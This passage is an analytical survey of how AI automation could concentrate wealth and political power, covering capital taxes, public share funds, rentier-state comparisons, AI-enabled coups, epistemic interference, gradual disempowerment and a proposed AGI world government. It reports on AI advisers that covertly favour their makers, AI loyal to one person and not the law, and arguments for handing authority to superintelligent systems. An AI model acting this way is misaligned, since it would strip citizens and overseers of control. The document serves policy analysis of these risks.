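Trammell and Patel's main proposal is a global tax on capital, with higher rates for larger fortunes. Such a tax would spread ownership as well as income. They want it to be global because investors can easily move to countries with lower taxes. Suppose an investor has equal amounts of capital in two countries, one country raises its tax, and all new investment goes to the other. The second country would have twice as much of the investor's capital as the first after roughly a decade with a 5% return, or after about a year and a half with a 30% return.

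The tax would also slow growth if it led people to save less, because a fully automated economy grows by reinvesting its output.

Albrecht argues that workers could end up paying for a tax on investment returns through lower wages. Suppose savers insist on a 5% return after tax. With a 50% tax, an investment has to earn 10% before tax, so nobody builds a machine that would earn 7%. The remaining workers have fewer machines to work with, and their wages fall. A global agreement would stop capital from moving abroad, but people could still avoid the tax by spending their money instead of investing it.

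Taxing capital can reduce investment and therefore wages. This is a serious objection while wages are most people's main income. It weakens as labour's share falls, because the government can give the tax revenue to the people who lose wages. If capital received 80% of national income, a 25% tax on that income would raise as much as all wages combined, less whatever the economy lost through lower investment.

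Other taxes would do less damage to saving:

- A flat tax on consumption takes the same share whenever people spend their money, so it gives them no reason to spend it sooner. But somebody who reinvests everything pays nothing, and ownership keeps concentrating.
- A tax on land and natural resources cannot drive them abroad. It could raise only about 5% of national income, since that is roughly all they earn.
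- A tax on large inheritances probably discourages saving less than a tax on the living. About half of the money people leave behind is money they would have spent if they had lived longer.

### Sharing ownership and gains

Governments could use a consumption tax to buy company shares and give them to everyone, an option Trammell and Imas discussed in their interview with Patel. Imas considers shares safer than a monthly payment, which the next government might stop. The difficulty is choosing which shares to buy, because the leading AI company may change.

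Suppose a public fund owned a tenth of all capital, and capital received 90% of income. If the economy became ten times as large and the population stayed the same, the fund could pay each person about 90% of today's average income. At 30% annual growth, the economy would reach that size in nine years.

But the fund faces the same problem as the person who spends half. If it paid out all its returns while everyone else's capital grew by 30% a year, its share would fall from 10% to less than 1% in ten years. To avoid this, it would have to reinvest most of its returns or receive new tax money every year.

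Pension funds already spread ownership. In 2022 about 58% of Americans held some shares, often through retirement accounts, though most held very little. Trammell and Patel suggest making it easier for small savers to pool their money and for fast-growing companies to go public. They also consider full state ownership of capital, with AI entrepreneurs competing to run businesses and citizens receiving the income. That would remove private fortunes but give enormous power to whoever controlled the state.

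People without capital would also gain from falling prices. Railways made far more money for the people who shipped goods on them than for railway owners and engineers, and competition between AI companies could pass most of the gains to their customers. But competition mainly removes monopoly profits. Owners would still earn the ordinary return on capital, which is enough to widen the wealth gap between them and people without capital.

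Voters might demand a larger share long before full automation. *Let them eat Nvidia chips*, a reply to Trammell and Patel, predicts redistribution or revolt before then. Redistribution could build on existing welfare systems, since rich countries already use taxes to pay pensions and disability benefits to people who don't work. Trammell and Patel expect redistribution to become easier as long as democracy lasts, because a government would no longer need to let people keep high incomes to encourage hard work. But voters may not keep enough power to insist on it.

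### Growing richer with a smaller share

Total wages can rise even as labour's share of income falls. If the economy became ten times as large and labour's share fell from 60% to 10%, total wages would still rise by two-thirds. They would fall only if labour's share dropped below 6%. In the Anthropic Institute's extreme scenario, total wages stay roughly the same because the larger economy offsets the smaller labour share.

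Stratechery's *AI and the Human Condition* asks whether it would matter who owned the robots if they met everybody's material wants. For food, medicine and other things that machines can make more of, absolute income matters most, and even small transfers from a much larger economy could make everyone better off than today. But as charlesd353 points out in *On Comparative Advantage & AGI*, no economic law guarantees that wages will cover the cost of living. People with no capital would be poor in absolute terms if their wages fell below that level and nobody shared the gains with them.

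Relative wealth matters more for goods in fixed supply. A person whose income doubled while the richest people's incomes rose a thousandfold could buy better food and medical care than today, but would probably be outbid for a house by the sea.

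## How economic dominance could turn into political control

Growth models cover output, wages and wealth but leave out laws, elections and armies, so they cannot show whether somebody who owned most of the world's machines would also decide how everyone else lives. Money buys influence today, but even the richest person needs the cooperation of many other people to set a country's taxes or have its police arrest somebody. AI could reduce the number of people whose cooperation is needed.

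### Why rulers have needed other people

Dean Ball, who leads OpenAI's Strategic Futures team, describes the modern state as the product of long bargaining between rulers, property owners and everyone else. In *Introducing Intelligence Age*, Ball (2026) explains that a government needs soldiers and police to enforce its decisions, officials to carry them out, and taxpayers to fund them, and all of these people can refuse.

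*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) draws on the historian Charles Tilly, who argued that states became more responsive to their people because they needed them as workers and soldiers. Governments that needed skilled workers built schools, and governments that needed motivated armies extended political rights. Even dictators need people to staff their security forces, and have to worry about coups and uprisings.

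The economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson explain democracy as a bargain between workers and the owners of capital. When workers threaten to revolt, the rich can promise to share their wealth, but they could break that promise once the threat has passed. Giving workers the vote makes the promise harder to break. On this account, democracy depends partly on workers' power to retaliate if the rich break the deal.

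### What changes if AI can fill these roles

The table summarises how people limit their rulers now, and what could happen if AI took over their work.

| Role | How people limit a ruler now | If AI does the work |
|---|---|---|
| Taxpayers | The state needs them to be productive and willing to pay | Revenue comes mainly from AI companies |
| Soldiers and police | They can refuse orders or let a government fall | Machines carry out orders, and better surveillance makes protest harder |
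| Officials and judges | They use their own judgement in applying the rules | AI applies the rules, which may become too complex for people to follow |
| Workers | They can strike | A strike does little damage |

A government could make these changes without wanting to weaken its citizens. Kulveit and colleagues expect states to automate in order to keep up with rivals, save money and provide better services. AI officials would also not take bribes or build up their own power, as long as they stayed under control.

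Private groups would need fewer people too. The Manhattan Project employed 130,000 people at its peak, and Amazon needs 1.5 million, according to 80,000 Hours. Large organisations have to persuade their staff that the work is at least acceptable. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, Rose Hadshar argued that AI would remove this limit and make it much easier to turn money into labour. A billionaire who wants a million workers today has to find, train and coordinate them. In future, a billionaire could pay to run a million copies of an AI system instead.

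The change would probably be uneven. If AI replaced office workers first, manual workers would become more valuable for a while and could use their stronger position to demand better political safeguards. Hadshar considers this a reason for hope, though that hope depends on people seeing the need for safeguards in time.

### What oil states suggest

Some governments already get most of their money without relying on their citizens' work. Political scientists call these countries rentier states, and most of them depend on oil revenue. Hadshar gave rough figures for how much government revenue comes from oil. Citizens of rentier states pay little tax and take less part in politics, while their rulers can use oil money to keep the army and powerful families loyal.

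| Country | Share of revenue from oil | Politics |
|---|---|---|
| Norway | 30% | Democracy |
| Gulf states | 70% | Little political representation |
| Equatorial Guinea | 90% | The ruling family treats the state's revenue as its own |

Norway may have stayed democratic because it had strong institutions before the oil money arrived. If so, established democracies might also survive automation. Or it may have stayed democratic because it depends less on oil than the other countries do. In that case, its example gives little reassurance, because AI could eventually provide nearly all government revenue. These cases can't show which explanation is right, since Norway differs from the others in both respects.

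Dependence on AI could also grow much faster than a country could adapt. If a government taxes all income at the same rate and computing power doubles every ten months, Restrepo's model of wages after AGI implies that the machines' share of revenue would rise from 30% to 70% in about two years, and to 90% in another 20 months. A country could go from Norway's level of dependence to Equatorial Guinea's in less than four years.

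*Position* (2026) recommends taxing AI before governments lose their incentive to look after citizens. It overstates its comparison with the Gulf states by claiming that most Saudis and Omanis live in abject poverty. Those states are better evidence that a government can provide for its citizens while giving them little political say.

Wider ownership of capital might reduce this risk. *Resolving the automation paradox* (2026) warns that a falling labour share could endanger democracy if workers own little capital, and gives Norway's oil fund as a counterexample. But a fund mainly provides income, and a government that controls it could stop the payments. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) goes further and proposes giving people economic leverage similar to workers' ability to withhold their labour.

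### Hadshar's three routes to extreme concentration

Hadshar's profile for 80,000 Hours describes three ways in which a few people could end up making all the important decisions.

Somebody could use AI to seize control of a government or another powerful institution. Coups almost never happen in mature democracies, partly because they require so many people to cooperate. Military AI that obeyed a particular person rather than the law would remove much of this protection. A seizure might not require a fully automated army, since small forces have sometimes overthrown governments when other soldiers did not intervene.

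A company or country could gain political control by outgrowing the rest of the world economically, or AI companies could provide so much of a government's revenue that politicians serve them instead of voters.

The third, which Hadshar calls epistemic interference, is damage to people's ability to understand what is happening and organise against it. Companies might keep their best AI secret, events might move too fast to follow, and people might rely on AI advisers that subtly favour their makers. Powerful groups could also use AI to manipulate the public or individual politicians.

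Hadshar is most worried about combinations of the three. In her fictional scenario, the US government puts AI development under a council of officials and company executives. The president wants to block a merger between two AI companies, but economic models produced by the council predict disaster, and the proposal fails. The companies' AI systems supply the council's analysis, and most citizens get their advice from the same companies. Elections can continue throughout such a process, but candidates might compete over how much money to give voters while a small group decides foreign policy and investment.

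The evidence for epistemic interference is weak. Hadshar found surprisingly little research on how it would work, although she thinks it could be decisive. Her interviewer cited a study finding that most people still get their news from trusted mainstream sources and are harder to mislead than many assume. But a British government study found AI models more persuasive than expert human campaigners in ordinary conversations. Better AI could also help people check facts, so the outcome may depend on whether the public gets tools nearly as good as those of the most powerful groups.

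In *New 80k problem profile*, Hadshar lists several disagreements among researchers:

- Some treat concentration among humans as a separate danger from AI taking power for itself. Others consider the distinction unimportant.
- Some worry mainly about one person or a handful in charge, others also about hundreds or thousands.
- Some expect deliberate seizure to matter most, while others emphasise economic forces.
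- Among those who worry about seizure, some fear the head of an AI company most, and others a head of state.

The last disagreement directly affects policy because stronger government control over AI companies would make it harder for a company to seize power, but could make it easier for an official to do so.

Researchers also disagree about how long such a regime would last. Nazi Germany lost a war, and the Soviet Union had to compete with countries that had different systems. A single dominant power would have no such rivals, and its automated security forces would not change sides. AI could also preserve a dictator's aims after the dictator's death. But Hadshar is sceptical of claims that anything will last forever, and thinks that even ten years of such rule would be worth preventing.

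### How one kind of power becomes another

The sociologist Michael Mann divides power into four kinds: economic, military, ideological and political. People often have one without the others. A senior intelligence official may have great authority but an ordinary salary, and a singer may influence millions of fans but have no military power.

One kind of power can be used to gain another. A business owner can fund a politician, and a general can take over a government. Today, both need other people who are willing to help. AI could make many of those people unnecessary by letting money buy labour, persuasion and perhaps armed force directly. This could happen even if several companies had equally good AI, because the owners of capital would all need workers less.

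Political power is especially important because other kinds of power tend to turn into it, and because it can redistribute them. A government can tax the rich, break up monopolies and keep the army under civilian control. A group that captures the government therefore also controls the main means of limiting its own power.

Developers could build some protections into AI itself by training systems to follow the law as well as their operators' orders, and by requiring several people to approve the most serious actions. Outside auditors could check whether a system secretly favours someone, and governments could use systems from different suppliers to watch one another. These measures would do most to limit military and political power. Economic power is harder to spread by technical means. Running open-weight models on a large scale, for example, still requires chips and data centres that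 a few companies control.

### Losing control without anyone seizing it

Kulveit and colleagues argue that people could lose most of their influence even if nobody tried to take it. They call this gradual disempowerment.

"Gradual Disempowerment" argues that people influence the economy, culture and the state in two ways. They make deliberate choices, such as how to vote and what to buy, and they also have influence because these systems cannot run without them. Companies need workers, who spend their wages as customers, and a state that needs taxpayers has to keep them healthy and educated. If AI replaces people, the influence they have from being needed disappears, and their deliberate choices have less effect because they have less money and bargaining power.

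Competition would drive companies and states to automate. A company that required human approval for every decision might lose to one that did not, and a state might fall behind a rival that automated its army and civil service. The economic and political effects would also reinforce one another, since companies that grew rich from automation could spend the money lobbying for more of it.

At first, people might live well while a growing share of the economy served purposes other than theirs. Kulveit and colleagues call this relative disempowerment. Under absolute disempowerment, people could no longer afford necessities because AI systems had outbid them for land and energy.

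Power might end up with AI systems rather than a few people, and it need not be concentrated at all. Many of the causes are the same as in Hadshar's account, so some remedies, such as making AI companies more open about their work, would help with both problems. Checking AI for secret loyalties, however, could prevent a coup but would not stop many companies from independently replacing their staff with AI for ordinary commercial reasons.

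The argument for gradual disempowerment is strong on incentives but weaker on why people would fail to respond. Competition can force a single company to automate, but a government can impose the same rule on every company in its territory. Competition between states is harder to control, so gradual disempowerment is most plausible where governments fear falling behind rivals if they slow down.

### Whether existing checks would hold

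Governments can tax companies, regulate them, break them up (as the United States did with Standard Oil in 1911), or take them over. *How to Count AIs* (2026) adds that people will still be able to vote, elect representatives and regulate AI, and that governments can redistribute the gains.

Rich democracies redistribute a large part of national income through taxes and benefits. *Algorithmic A-Legality* (2025) therefore goes too far when it argues that, because democracies have not stopped private wealth from producing great inequality, it is delusional to expect them to control AI. A more serious difficulty is that a state strong enough to control AI companies could itself concentrate power. For example, a government that nationalised the leading company would control both the best AI and the army.

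People also have political rights for reasons other than their economic value. Pensioners and unemployed people can vote, and earlier generations fought for that right. Hadshar agrees that countries such as the United States would probably keep elections, but she doubts that values alone would be enough to protect political rights, because most people in the world do not live in democracies and values can change. The political scientist Adam Przeworski observed that no democracy richer than Argentina was in 1975 had ever fallen, although Turkey may now be an exception. This record is encouraging, but it comes entirely from countries that needed their citizens to work.

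In a 2026 Reuters/Ipsos survey, 57% of Americans opposed building a data centre in their community, and 77% worried that data centres would raise electricity costs (Castro, 2026, *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*). Such opposition could slow AI down, but it is not aimed at concentrated power. Hadshar expects voters who lose their jobs to demand better payments rather than stronger checks on government.

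Today's elites have even more to lose, and much more influence. Politicians, billionaires and rival AI companies should want to stop anyone else from becoming dominant. Hadshar replies that they may be distracted by war or unemployment, or may not be able to tell a seizure of power from ordinary lobbying. Owners of capital could also become so rich that they don't resist. Competition among elites might prevent one person from taking over, but still leave everyone outside the elite without a say.

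Great fortunes have often failed to buy political control. Michael Bloomberg spent about $1 billion of his own money on his 2020 presidential campaign and won only American Samoa. Mikhail Khodorkovsky was Russia's richest man when the government arrested him in 2003. Both cases fit the bargaining account, because neither man's money could replace the voters or police he needed on his side. These cases are good evidence that wealth does not automatically become power, but weaker evidence about a world where money can buy AI to do the work of campaigners, officials and soldiers.

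The size of the fortunes could matter too. In an interview with the podcast host Robert Wiblin, Ball worried about imbalances of power if AI companies became worth $50 trillion. That is about 33 times Anthropic's value when it sold shares to the public, and an eighth of Davidson's estimate of all the world's physical capital.

Most of these checks should work best while people still do much of the work, because voters, workers and governments would then have the means to resist and time to use them. Hadshar doubts that such resistance would succeed, mainly because change may be too fast and people may not understand it. Neither reason applies strongly if the transition is slow and information is open, but even then she worries about leaders who weaken democratic institutions from within.

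### A world government nobody planned

A very fast transition could leave almost no time for these checks to work. In Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026), William MacAskill argues that the first project to build AGI could then become a world government in practice.

The project would have to decide whose instructions its AI follows, and the obvious choice is its own governing board. If a large intelligence explosion followed, the project could gain a decisive strategic advantage unless others acted quickly. The board would then decide what happened to the world, including whether to share the technology with everyone.

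MacAskill considers a private company the least likely to reach this position, because its government could monitor it and take control of it. A government project would face only other countries, which could threaten war or withhold parts for making chips until they received a copy of the AI. A coalition would be harder to stop, since it could include the whole chip supply chain and would leave fewer powerful rivals.

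He nevertheless thinks this danger strengthens the case for a coalition of democracies. If one member became authoritarian, the others could oppose it. He suggests a temporary arrangement that members would have to renegotiate after a set number of years. Each country would have a fixed share of the votes, roughly in proportion to its population at the start, so that it couldn't gain power by rapidly increasing its population, perhaps with digital citizens. Countries outside the project would receive major benefits and credible promises that it would respect their sovereignty.

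The most controversial part of the proposal is that it leaves out most of the world's people. MacAskill argues that the United States would not accept a global democracy, and that moving from one ruler to a hundred million voters adds much more diversity of values than then including all eight billion people. He also cites a survey of 24 countries in which 64% of people thought rule by a strong leader or the military would be a good way to govern, compared with 31% in the countries most likely to join the project.

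MacAskill presents these ideas as tentative and does not claim they would be best overall. Their main weakness is that the promises they rely on would be hard to enforce. In Acemoglu and Robinson's account, workers needed the vote because they could not trust a promise to share wealth later. Members of the coalition, and especially countries outside it, would likewise be unable to trust a promise to renegotiate or respect their sovereignty once the project was strong enough to ignore them.

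### Agreements and disputes in 2026

In September 2026 six AI companies signed a voluntary accord with President Trump. According to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026), it covers internal controls, audits and oversight by company boards. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reports that the White House was considering making it binding. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summed up the terms as pressing ahead, projecting optimism, and self-policing.

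The accord shows that the government can get the leading companies to negotiate, but not that it can make them do something they strongly oppose. Its move to hold back Anthropic's models was a better test of state power. Neither example shows who would limit the government if it controlled the most advanced AI.

In November, leaders of AI companies argued in public about how much people should let AI decide. Mills (2026) reported in *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency* that some Anthropic employees think humanity will, and in many cases should, hand authority to superintelligent systems. Mills also quoted earlier remarks by Anthropic's head, Dario Amodei, in favour of handing over decisions in "life-critical" cases. Alexandr Wang of Meta and Sam Altman of OpenAI spoke against a handover without naming Anthropic.

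Amodei called it absurd to suggest that he wanted people to surrender their free will, and said AI should remain subject to legitimate democratic processes. Axios stood by Mills's report. Castro explains that Amodei distinguishes between AI governing society and AI completing a task, such as driving a car or designing a cancer drug. He also said companies may need to slow or stop automation in some cases, including when AI helps build its successors without adequate human supervision.

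The distinction is useful, but gradual disempowerment could happen one task at a time. A ministry might let AI write its reports, then assess applications, then draft its rules, without anybody deciding that AI should govern. People could reverse this as long as they still understood the work well enough to do it themselves. The historian Yuval Noah Harari, whom Castro also quotes, fears that within five to twenty years nobody will understand finance or politics.

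Amodei accused unnamed rivals of talking about human control for commercial and political advantage without changing what they build. His own company has similar interests. All these companies sell AI that takes over more and more work, so their public support for human control is weak evidence of which decisions people will keep making.
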